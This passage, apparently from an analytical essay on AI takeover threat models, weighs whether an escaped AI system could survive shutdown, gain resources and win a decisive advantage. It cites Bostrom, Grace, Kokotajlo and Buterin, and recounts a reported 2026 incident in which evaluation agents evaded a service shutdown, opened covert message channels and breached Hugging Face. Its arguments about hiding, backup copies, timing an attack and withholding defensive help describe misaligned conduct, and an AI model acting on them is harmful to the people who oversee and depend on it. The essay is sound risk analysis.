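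Yudkowsky and Soares give their system, Sable, a better reason to expect cooperation. Sable still needs people to run power stations and factories, so it does not kill everyone at once. Instead, it causes an epidemic that makes people willing to put it in charge of more of the economy. This deals with Sable's dependence on people, but the plan needs a disease with the right effects, a laboratory where someone will make it, and a public that trusts the AI system offering a cure. It also needs rival AI systems, doctors and intelligence agencies to miss where the disease came from.

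The mail-order scenario would avoid most of this, but only with a scientific breakthrough that nobody has shown to be possible. Without one, an AI system would have to use the same slow methods as everyone else, such as setting up a company, hiring contractors and buying robots or laboratory equipment. These are all legal, and a company whose real owner was an AI system might operate for a long time before anyone noticed.

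An ordinary company still depends on suppliers, banks and the law. The system would need armed supporters or weapons to turn the company's premises into the kind of defended headquarters Karnofsky described, and gathering either would make the system much easier to notice.

None of the replication experiments tested any of this. The July agents stayed within computer networks, and the biology trial found no significant benefit from AI help in a real laboratory. The case for this link therefore rests almost entirely on expectations about future abilities, whereas the earlier links have been at least partly demonstrated.

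### Surviving a response

Ord thought that a system with thousands of hidden copies would be practically impossible to destroy, because no government could search and erase every hard drive in the world. Air and colleagues similarly argue that copies that are running have no single off switch once they have spread beyond their original computers.

Authorities could limit the damage without erasing every copy. They could disconnect infected servers, require providers to check who was renting powerful processors, and make it harder to buy new chips without identification. A few copies might survive on machines that nobody checked, but they would have little computing power and few chances to get more.

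The July incident supports both sides of this argument. OpenAI was slow to recognize what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about earlier activity in the same series of tests, but on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. On 5 July the company shut down an internal service that agents had taken over. It set up a clean replacement and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages, and they reached the open internet that day. It took OpenAI until 19 July to detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack.

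Clearing out the old service failed because the underlying models were still available, so new agents could make similar discoveries without receiving anything from the old ones. A developer that deletes one misbehaving agent may therefore solve little if it immediately starts another.

Hugging Face's security staff and their AI agents responded faster, detecting the intrusion and cutting off access on 13 July, two days after the main break-in began. The attacking agents' stolen credentials stopped working, and some of these agents waited for the service to come back. The attack was fading by then because many of the attacking agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

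Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reserve the highest of their five warning levels for cases in which corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs on a large scale. The July incident did not reach that level, since revoking access and stopping the model worked. But this was an easy test in one respect, because the agents were trying to pass an exercise, not to survive, and had little reason to prepare for a shutdown. A system that expected people to try to shut it down would hide more carefully and keep backup copies.

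The first serious case might also make later ones harder. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, describes self-replicating AI systems spreading widely from the middle of 2026. Repeated crises then push governments to cooperate, and power ends up shared between political blocs instead of falling to one system. The story shows why spreading widely can work against a system that needs everyone else to stay divided, though it is not evidence that events would go this way.

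### Lasting survival and decisive advantage

A system could survive online and still have almost no prospect of ruling the world. The hardest part of surviving is keeping a steady supply of suitable computers while people try to take them away. That seems likely to become easier as small models improve. A modest open-weight model that cost a few dollars an hour to run, drew little attention and occasionally moved to new computers might last for years. Its weights would already be public, so it would not need help stealing them, and people would have trouble checking all of the world's millions of powerful graphics cards.

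Staying hidden would also limit what the system could do. A small population of hidden copies would have less computing power than a single large AI company and would have to use some of it to avoid detection. If the copies used more computing power to grow, they would become easier to find.

Physical action is the hardest part of getting from internet access alone to a decisive strategic advantage. Until a system controls the electricity and hardware it runs on, or can threaten anyone who would cut them off, its survival depends on people failing to find it or choosing to leave it alone. Money, copies of itself and human helpers can help it survive longer, but only force, indispensability or some new technology would end that dependence. The system would also have to end it before governments organized against it.

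Ord acknowledged that his argument became more speculative at this point. He thought that a system with stolen computers, money and human helpers would be about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld, though much harder to eliminate. To go further, it might improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons, manipulate world leaders or have its helpers use weapons of mass destruction. Criminal organizations have survived for generations with money, weapons and members in many countries, but none has come close to ruling the world, so an escaped system would need some ability that they lack.

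## What does the framework assume, and which assumptions are disputed?

Bostrom and later writers who expect an AI system to succeed where criminal organizations have failed rely on six main assumptions about intelligence, the system and its opponents.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is the main limit on power | A more intelligent system stays weak because it lacks something else, such as factories or legal rights |
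| Persuasion and strategy have room for far more than human skill | The system cannot reliably win helpers or outplan its opponents |
| The leading system has no close rivals | Others can match its weapons and plans |
| Opponents do not adapt in time | People or other AI systems stop it while it prepares, or survive its attack |
| The system's copies act together | The copies may be powerful, but nobody holds the advantage |
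| There is a threshold, and the system can tell when it has crossed it | The system attacks too early or never attacks |

Most of the disagreement concerns causes and predictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on a long-running interview podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and in 82 percent of the pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other. The two sides differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, but rarely disagreed about present facts. Evidence can in principle settle such questions, although for some of these assumptions it may arrive only with systems much more capable than today's.

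### Is intelligence what limits power?

Ernest Davis doubted that bigger brains always bring more power. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse, but it does not govern mice.

Katja Grace developed this objection in 2022 in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of the many people before him who shared what they learned. If Grace is right, Bostrom's comparison between humans and other animals shows what a large, connected society can do rather than what one clever individual can do.

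The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it. Grace concludes that anyone who expects a system somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than such a project could is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

However, an AI system can join the society that made Bob powerful by reading what people have written. It can also run as many copies, which together could amount to a society. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She notes another exception in a footnote. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to a certain difficulty, then all of humanity is stuck at that level, and a system slightly better than the best mathematician is ahead of everyone. The weakness in HAWK that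 specialists had missed for two years may be an example.

Besides knowledge, society gives Bob a job, legal rights and people who listen to him, and his power depends on these too. Grace points out that people may not grant these things to AI systems, and that the money a system earns normally goes to its owner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows. A system could get around such limits by working through a human helper or a company, but it would then depend on the helper's loyalty or on nobody looking closely at the company.

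Grace also looks for signs that cleverer people dominate others, and finds few. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and the high-IQ society Mensa does not have a major influence on the world. This is limited evidence about AI, because people with high IQs cannot copy themselves or work a thousand times faster than their colleagues. It still undermines the idea that a small advantage in intelligence will outweigh large disadvantages in money, allies and reputation.

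Experiments and manufacturing set further limits. *Against racing to AGI* cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies and argue that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Running an AI system faster or making more copies of it does little to speed up the factories that make these weapons.

Bostrom would reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a different route, as in the mail-order scenario, where one helper and a few packages replace an entire industry. That reply works only if such a route exists, so the assumption is most reliable for tasks a system can finish on a computer, such as hacking and mathematics, and least reliable for weapons and industry.

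### Is there room far above human skill?

Grace uses the word "headroom" for the distance between human performance and the best possible performance. She thinks there is probably a lot of headroom in general, but that it varies greatly between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, because even a careful child can play perfectly and always get at least a draw. Forks are already nearly as good as they can be, but we learned from calculators that people had been very far from the limit in arithmetic.

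Persuasion and strategy matter most here, because a system that starts with few resources depends on them. Grace describes a world in which there is little room to improve either. In that world, people soon become much better at resisting much better advertising, and plans only slightly more complicated than today's fail because the world is too unpredictable.

A calculation shows how unpredictability could limit even a superb strategist. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Let e be the initial error, E the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, and d the time in which errors double. The forecast then stays useful for

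useful time = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

If forecasting errors double every week, a system with information a thousand times more accurate than ours can predict only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Nobody knows whether errors in political forecasts grow this way. If they do, Bostrom's covert phase, with its long and detailed plan, is harder to carry out than he supposed.

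A strategist doesn't have to predict everything, though. It can prepare for many possibilities, react quickly and push events in directions that are easier to foresee. In a contest, it only has to be better than its opponent. Chess programs beat every human champion without playing perfectly. Grace accepts that competitive tasks probably leave a lot of room for AI systems to beat humans, even if the prize gets no bigger. But greater skill helps only if a good defender can still lose. A good noughts and crosses player can always force a draw, and defending a well-guarded missile submarine may be more like that than like chess.

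People will also have AI tools, so Grace argues that the right comparison is between an AI system with its own goals and people who use AI without such goals. A 2022 image generator would have astonished an artist in 2015, but not one who already had an image generator. A commenter on her essay replied that two AI systems working together would beat a human working with one, because the human would slow the partnership down. Grace had partly anticipated this objection. She expects the human's slowness to matter in fast exchanges but much less in large, one-off decisions, where using a tool adds little time. People would have more chance to use their tools in a takeover that unfolded over months than in one that took hours.

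Critics of Grace's essay add that developers will not stop at slightly superhuman systems. Even if most tasks have little headroom, a takeover needs headroom in only a few, and each new generation of AI would come closer to the level a takeover requires. This is a good reason to doubt that limited headroom offers permanent safety. But the required level also rises as people get better tools and more experience controlling AI, so progress in AI does not by itself bring a takeover closer.

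### Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

The economist Robin Hanson has long questioned the idea that a small project could become better at innovation than everyone else put together. He argues that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, so the project would need an advance that came in one large jump, improved its abilities across the board and stayed secret for a long time. Hanson considers each property rare. If one major advance in ten had each property, and the properties were independent, only one in a thousand would have all three.

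Hanson also reasons from the history of economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to this method. It argues that the most reliable way to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction is to work out the effects from what we know about explosions and economies. That is good advice when the mechanism is well understood. For AI, the mechanism depends on how hard each further improvement will be, and nobody has measured that, so past growth remains relevant evidence.

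Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slower takeoff, which would seem to favour Hanson, could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined AI progress as a second Industrial Revolution, 10 to 100 times faster than the first. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, could have defeated the world of 1910. If history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

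Kokotajlo explained how a project could build up such a lead by supposing that each project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. For example, if there are 1,000 public discoveries, a leader with 60 secret ones can use 1,060, while each of three rivals with 40 secret ones can use 1,040. The leader is ahead of each rival even though the three together have made twice as many secret discoveries. If the rivals shared their secrets, and none of these overlapped, they would have 1,120 discoveries and overtake the leader. Kokotajlo thought that such a coalition would be hard to form and would leak.

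One reader argued that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in the Europe of 1910, which could not have supplied its tanks. Others pointed out that a project gives up income if it keeps its discoveries secret instead of selling them. In a rapidly growing economy, its backers would soon be poor compared with the owners of firms that did sell, and the project would fall behind in computing power. But a government could tax those firms to pay for a secret project, and a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked.

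Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls a key step in his earlier argument "importantly flawed". He still thought a slow takeoff could end in a decisive advantage, but he now saw a strong tendency in the other direction when many projects share in the progress. One reason leads might shrink is that a lead of a fixed number of months becomes harder to keep as progress accelerates. If a leader is 100 discoveries ahead and its rivals make 100 a year, they need a year to reach its present position. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, they need only about five weeks.

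Whether the leading AI system increases its lead also depends on how AI systems grow. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described three cases in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. If all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If they grow faster than exponentially, the ratio widens. In the worst case, one project finds an improvement that takes it far ahead in a single step.

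An example with invented numbers shows how much the second case could matter. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to capability, so that capability C grows at a rate of C² a year. A system that starts at C₀ has capability C₀ ÷ (1 − C₀t) after t years. The follower starts at 1 and the leader at 1.1.

| Years passed | Leader ÷ follower, exponential growth | Leader ÷ follower, faster growth |
|---|---|---|
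| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 11 |

The leader's capability would become infinite shortly afterwards, which is impossible, so something must slow its growth before then. The question is whether this happens before or after the leader has pulled decisively ahead.

Gradual progress can also be very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. It reports researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. On that schedule, a project's six-month lead would cover about an eighth of the whole transition.

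*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that leads would be large enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Competitors can catch up by training their own models on the leader's answers, or by stealing the leader's weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can resist the best-equipped state attackers. Kokotajlo told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major laboratories say the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated those laboratories already.

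Model theft is a better safeguard against a dominant company than against a dominant AI system. If the stolen model has a hidden goal of gaining power, the theft gives it a second place to run and more computers. The theft then creates a rival to the original model only if the copies have different aims or the thieves successfully retrain them.

The paper's response to the possibility of an intelligence explosion has a similar limit. It accepts that an explosion could quickly create a large lead, but argues that such rapid progress would make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, and therefore its advantage. This gives states a reason not to race, but it offers no reassurance to someone worried about AI systems taking power.

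### Would opponents adapt?

The forecast *AI 2027*, co-written by Kokotajlo, has an ending in which an AI system called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. It secretly infects people around the world with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though the forecast expects medicine to have cured cancer and ageing by 2030.

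Buterin estimates what better defences could do against an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people might cut it to a third of what remained, and stronger immune systems might divide it by another 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease stops spreading when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Combined defences would reduce that number from 15 to 0.8 in this calculation, and the disease would die out. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the factor by which the defences reduce transmission. With a tenfold reduction, each person would still infect 1.5 others and the disease would keep spreading. An engineered disease might also be more infectious than any natural one. The calculation shows that defence could make a large difference, but not that it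 would be sufficient.

Buterin is similarly hopeful about computer security and persuasion. In the short run, an attacker with the best AI for finding software flaws has the advantage. But if developers have similar AI, they can find and fix the flaws before releasing the software. Against manipulation, he proposes that people use AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same forecast in one of the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, comparing the assistant to a spam filter. Buterin thinks protecting politicians, officials and a few others whose decisions matter most might be enough.

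These defences work only if the leading AI does not control all the local authorities that protect people, cannot disable every country's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin adds that defences can be useful without guaranteeing survival, because an AI system that already has a powerful position would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail. Shulman's rule for when a system attacks supports this claim. If the system values victory at 100, failure at 0 and its existing position at 90, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 90 percent. Defences that lower the chance from 99 to 85 percent would deter it. They would not deter a hunted system that valued its present position at 5, so partial defences work best against systems with a lot to lose.

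Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that real events would probably be messier than the forecast. His main objection is that someone has to build the defences, and in the scenario every superintelligence is misaligned. The most capable systems have also used their lead to buy out or defeat their competitors. If people asked these systems for protective devices, the systems could do the work badly or neglect the projects that would stop them. Aligned AI might arrive too late. Kokotajlo expects that making a system safe would set a company back by more than three months, and he fears that even a six-month lead would be too much to overcome.

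Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems small when rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and that an attacker needs factories and drones as much as a defender needs air filters. He also suggested a way to catch an AI system that was holding back. The company could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the system had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on which omissions were suspicious. He pointed out that outsiders today could list many measures that OpenAI should take to prevent a concentration of power, but people still don't agree that it is acting in bad faith by not taking them.

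Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI tends to keep up with harmful AI, nobody had built a system to talk people out of psychosis caused by AI before the problem appeared. His example suggests that people often neglect a defence until they see the harm. Whether they would then have time to respond depends on how quickly the danger grows.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power would have reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, rather than wait for it to cause harm, because the nuclear power might be unable to retaliate afterwards. The attacker could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and hope to keep the war limited. *Against racing to AGI* examines mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to turn this danger into a system of deterrence. States would refrain from building superintelligence because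 they expected others to sabotage the attempt.

The paper finds that such deterrence might slow AI temporarily but could not stop it permanently. As algorithms and chips improved, a project would no longer need a few enormous data centres that an enemy could find and hit. A state might also attack a harmless facility by mistake and start a nuclear war. The extra time would still be valuable if people used it to improve safety and defences.

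This kind of deterrence protects mainly against large projects with known locations. An escaped system spread across rented computers in many countries has no capital city or data centre to threaten. Bombing the machines would mean attacking the countries that host them, and most of their governments would not know the system was there. Nuclear retaliation would threaten such a system only once it openly controlled territory or infrastructure.

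### Would the copies act as one?

Kokotajlo counts copies of an AI system as a single mind. He told Rodriguez that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of up to three of their best AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) likewise accepts that the parts of an AI system would never betray the whole, because they have the same interests.

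That conclusion depends on the copies' goals. Two copies that both aim to fill the world with paperclips share a goal, and either would sacrifice itself if that produced more paperclips. Two copies that each aim to complete their own task, or to keep themselves running, can come into conflict even though their goals are worded identically, like two people who both want the last seat on a train. In the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own exercises to help the group, but they were already running out of computing budget and so had less to lose.

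Copies can also disagree about facts. Millions of them working in different places would learn different things, and some might conclude that it was time to act while others did not. Hanson says a takeover would require managing enormous internal coordination problems.

A comparison with corporations shows why it matters whether an AI system's copies would be loyal to one another. Grace rewrites the standard argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and do not fully share human values, yet few people expect one to conquer the world. The usual reply is that the people in a corporation can restrain it, a safeguard that an AI system made of loyal copies would lack. If the copies were not loyal to one another, the system would be more like a corporation, and the comparison would be a stronger objection to the standard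 argument.

Systems with different aims might cooperate anyway. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to join forces against humanity and divide the gains if no aligned superintelligence existed. Another participant suggested that one of them might do better by making a deal with people. If three AI systems shared everything equally, each would get a third, but people could offer 80 percent to the one that helped them defeat the others. Assuming its fellow AIs were sure to keep their word and each plan was sure to succeed, a system would prefer the human offer if it thought people were more than 42 percent likely to honour theirs:

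80% × p > 33.3%, which means p > 42%

A third participant, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people could not enforce the bargain, because the superintelligence would betray them once it no longer needed them, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would contain a hidden flaw. This is a strong objection to relying on such a deal for safety, but a weaker argument that the AI systems would stay united, because one could still defect in order to betray everyone in turn. Wu adds that rival systems might protect people without caring about them, since each would want to stop the others from gaining by humanity's destruction.

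Another reader of Kokotajlo's post noted that even thousands of AI companies would use similar training methods and data. Their systems could then have similar aims and fail in similar ways, so the number of companies is a poor measure of the number of independent agents.

### Could a system tell when it was strong enough?

Bostrom's system hides until it is sure to win, and then acts. Wu doubts that any fixed level of capability makes a system dominant, because dominance depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. The gap must also last long enough for the leader to use it, and turning a breakthrough into power can take years. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in 1945. During such a delay, rivals need only find a way to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than finding a way to dominate everyone.

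A decisive advantage could therefore last only a few weeks. The system would have to recognise the opportunity from incomplete information, because armies keep their defences secret and it could not rehearse taking over the world. Current models are poor judges even of their own research results, though a superintelligence would presumably be much better.

Misjudgements are especially likely to matter if there are many systems. Suppose ten systems are all too weak to win, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of badly overestimating its strength. The chance that at least one does so is

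1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The first takeover attempt would then probably come from an overconfident system and fail. That could give people a warning, provided the attempt did not kill a large part of humanity. In another of the podcast interviews, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy stressed that existential risks, unlike ordinary failures of computer security, allow no second chance.

A cautious system could allow for its own errors by waiting until it was far stronger than it thought necessary. This is the best reply to the objection, because the argument then requires only that the system's advantage be large enough, not that the system estimate it exactly. But waiting is risky if people might discover the system in the meantime. If the risk of discovery is 10 percent each month, the chance of remaining hidden for three more months is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A system with a 60 percent chance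 of winning today should wait those three months only if the delay would raise that chance above about 82 percent, since 0.73 × 0.82 is about 0.6. A system in no danger of discovery could wait much longer.

### Which assumptions matter most from each starting point?

The relative importance of these assumptions depends on whether the system starts with only an internet connection or already works inside a leading laboratory or a major government. The table ranks them from 1 (most important) to 6. The ranks are judgements of how much each case would weaken if the assumption were false, not how likely the assumption is to be true.

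| Assumption | Internet access alone | Well-resourced system |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the main limit on power | 1: it has almost nothing else to rely on | 5: it already has computers, staff or weapons |
| Opponents do not adapt in time | 2: it stays weak for a long time, and people could cut off its computers | 3: it needs less time, but it works among people who check on it |
| The leader has no close rivals | 3: it must overtake companies and states that start far ahead | 2: it may lead already, but other laboratories and nuclear powers could block it |
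| There is room far above human skill | 4: it must persuade strangers and outplan experts without official authority | 6: expert human skill may be enough if it has many copies or an army |
| The copies act together | 5: it has few copies at first, so disunity matters mainly as it grows | 1: its strength may consist of millions of copies that other people use and supervise |
| It can recognize the threshold | 6: it must survive and grow for a long time before the question arises | 4: one premature move could lose it everything it has |

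The ranking of the first two assumptions is least doubtful for the internet case. A poor system that could not turn intelligence into resources would stay poor, and one whose opponents learned quickly would lose computers faster than it could replace them. For the well-resourced system, the top two assumptions are closer together. A government's army of robots could perhaps seize one country even if the robots' aims differed slightly, but it could hardly rule the world if the robots began to fight one another.

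The assumption about rivals is also harder to satisfy for a system with only internet access than its rank suggests. When a model escapes from a laboratory by copying its weights, the original stays behind, and the developer has more computers to run it on. The escaped copy therefore starts with at least one potential rival that is equally capable and has more computing power. If the original shares the copy's aims and can deceive the developer, it becomes an ally, but the takeover would then depend on a system inside the laboratory as well as on internet access.
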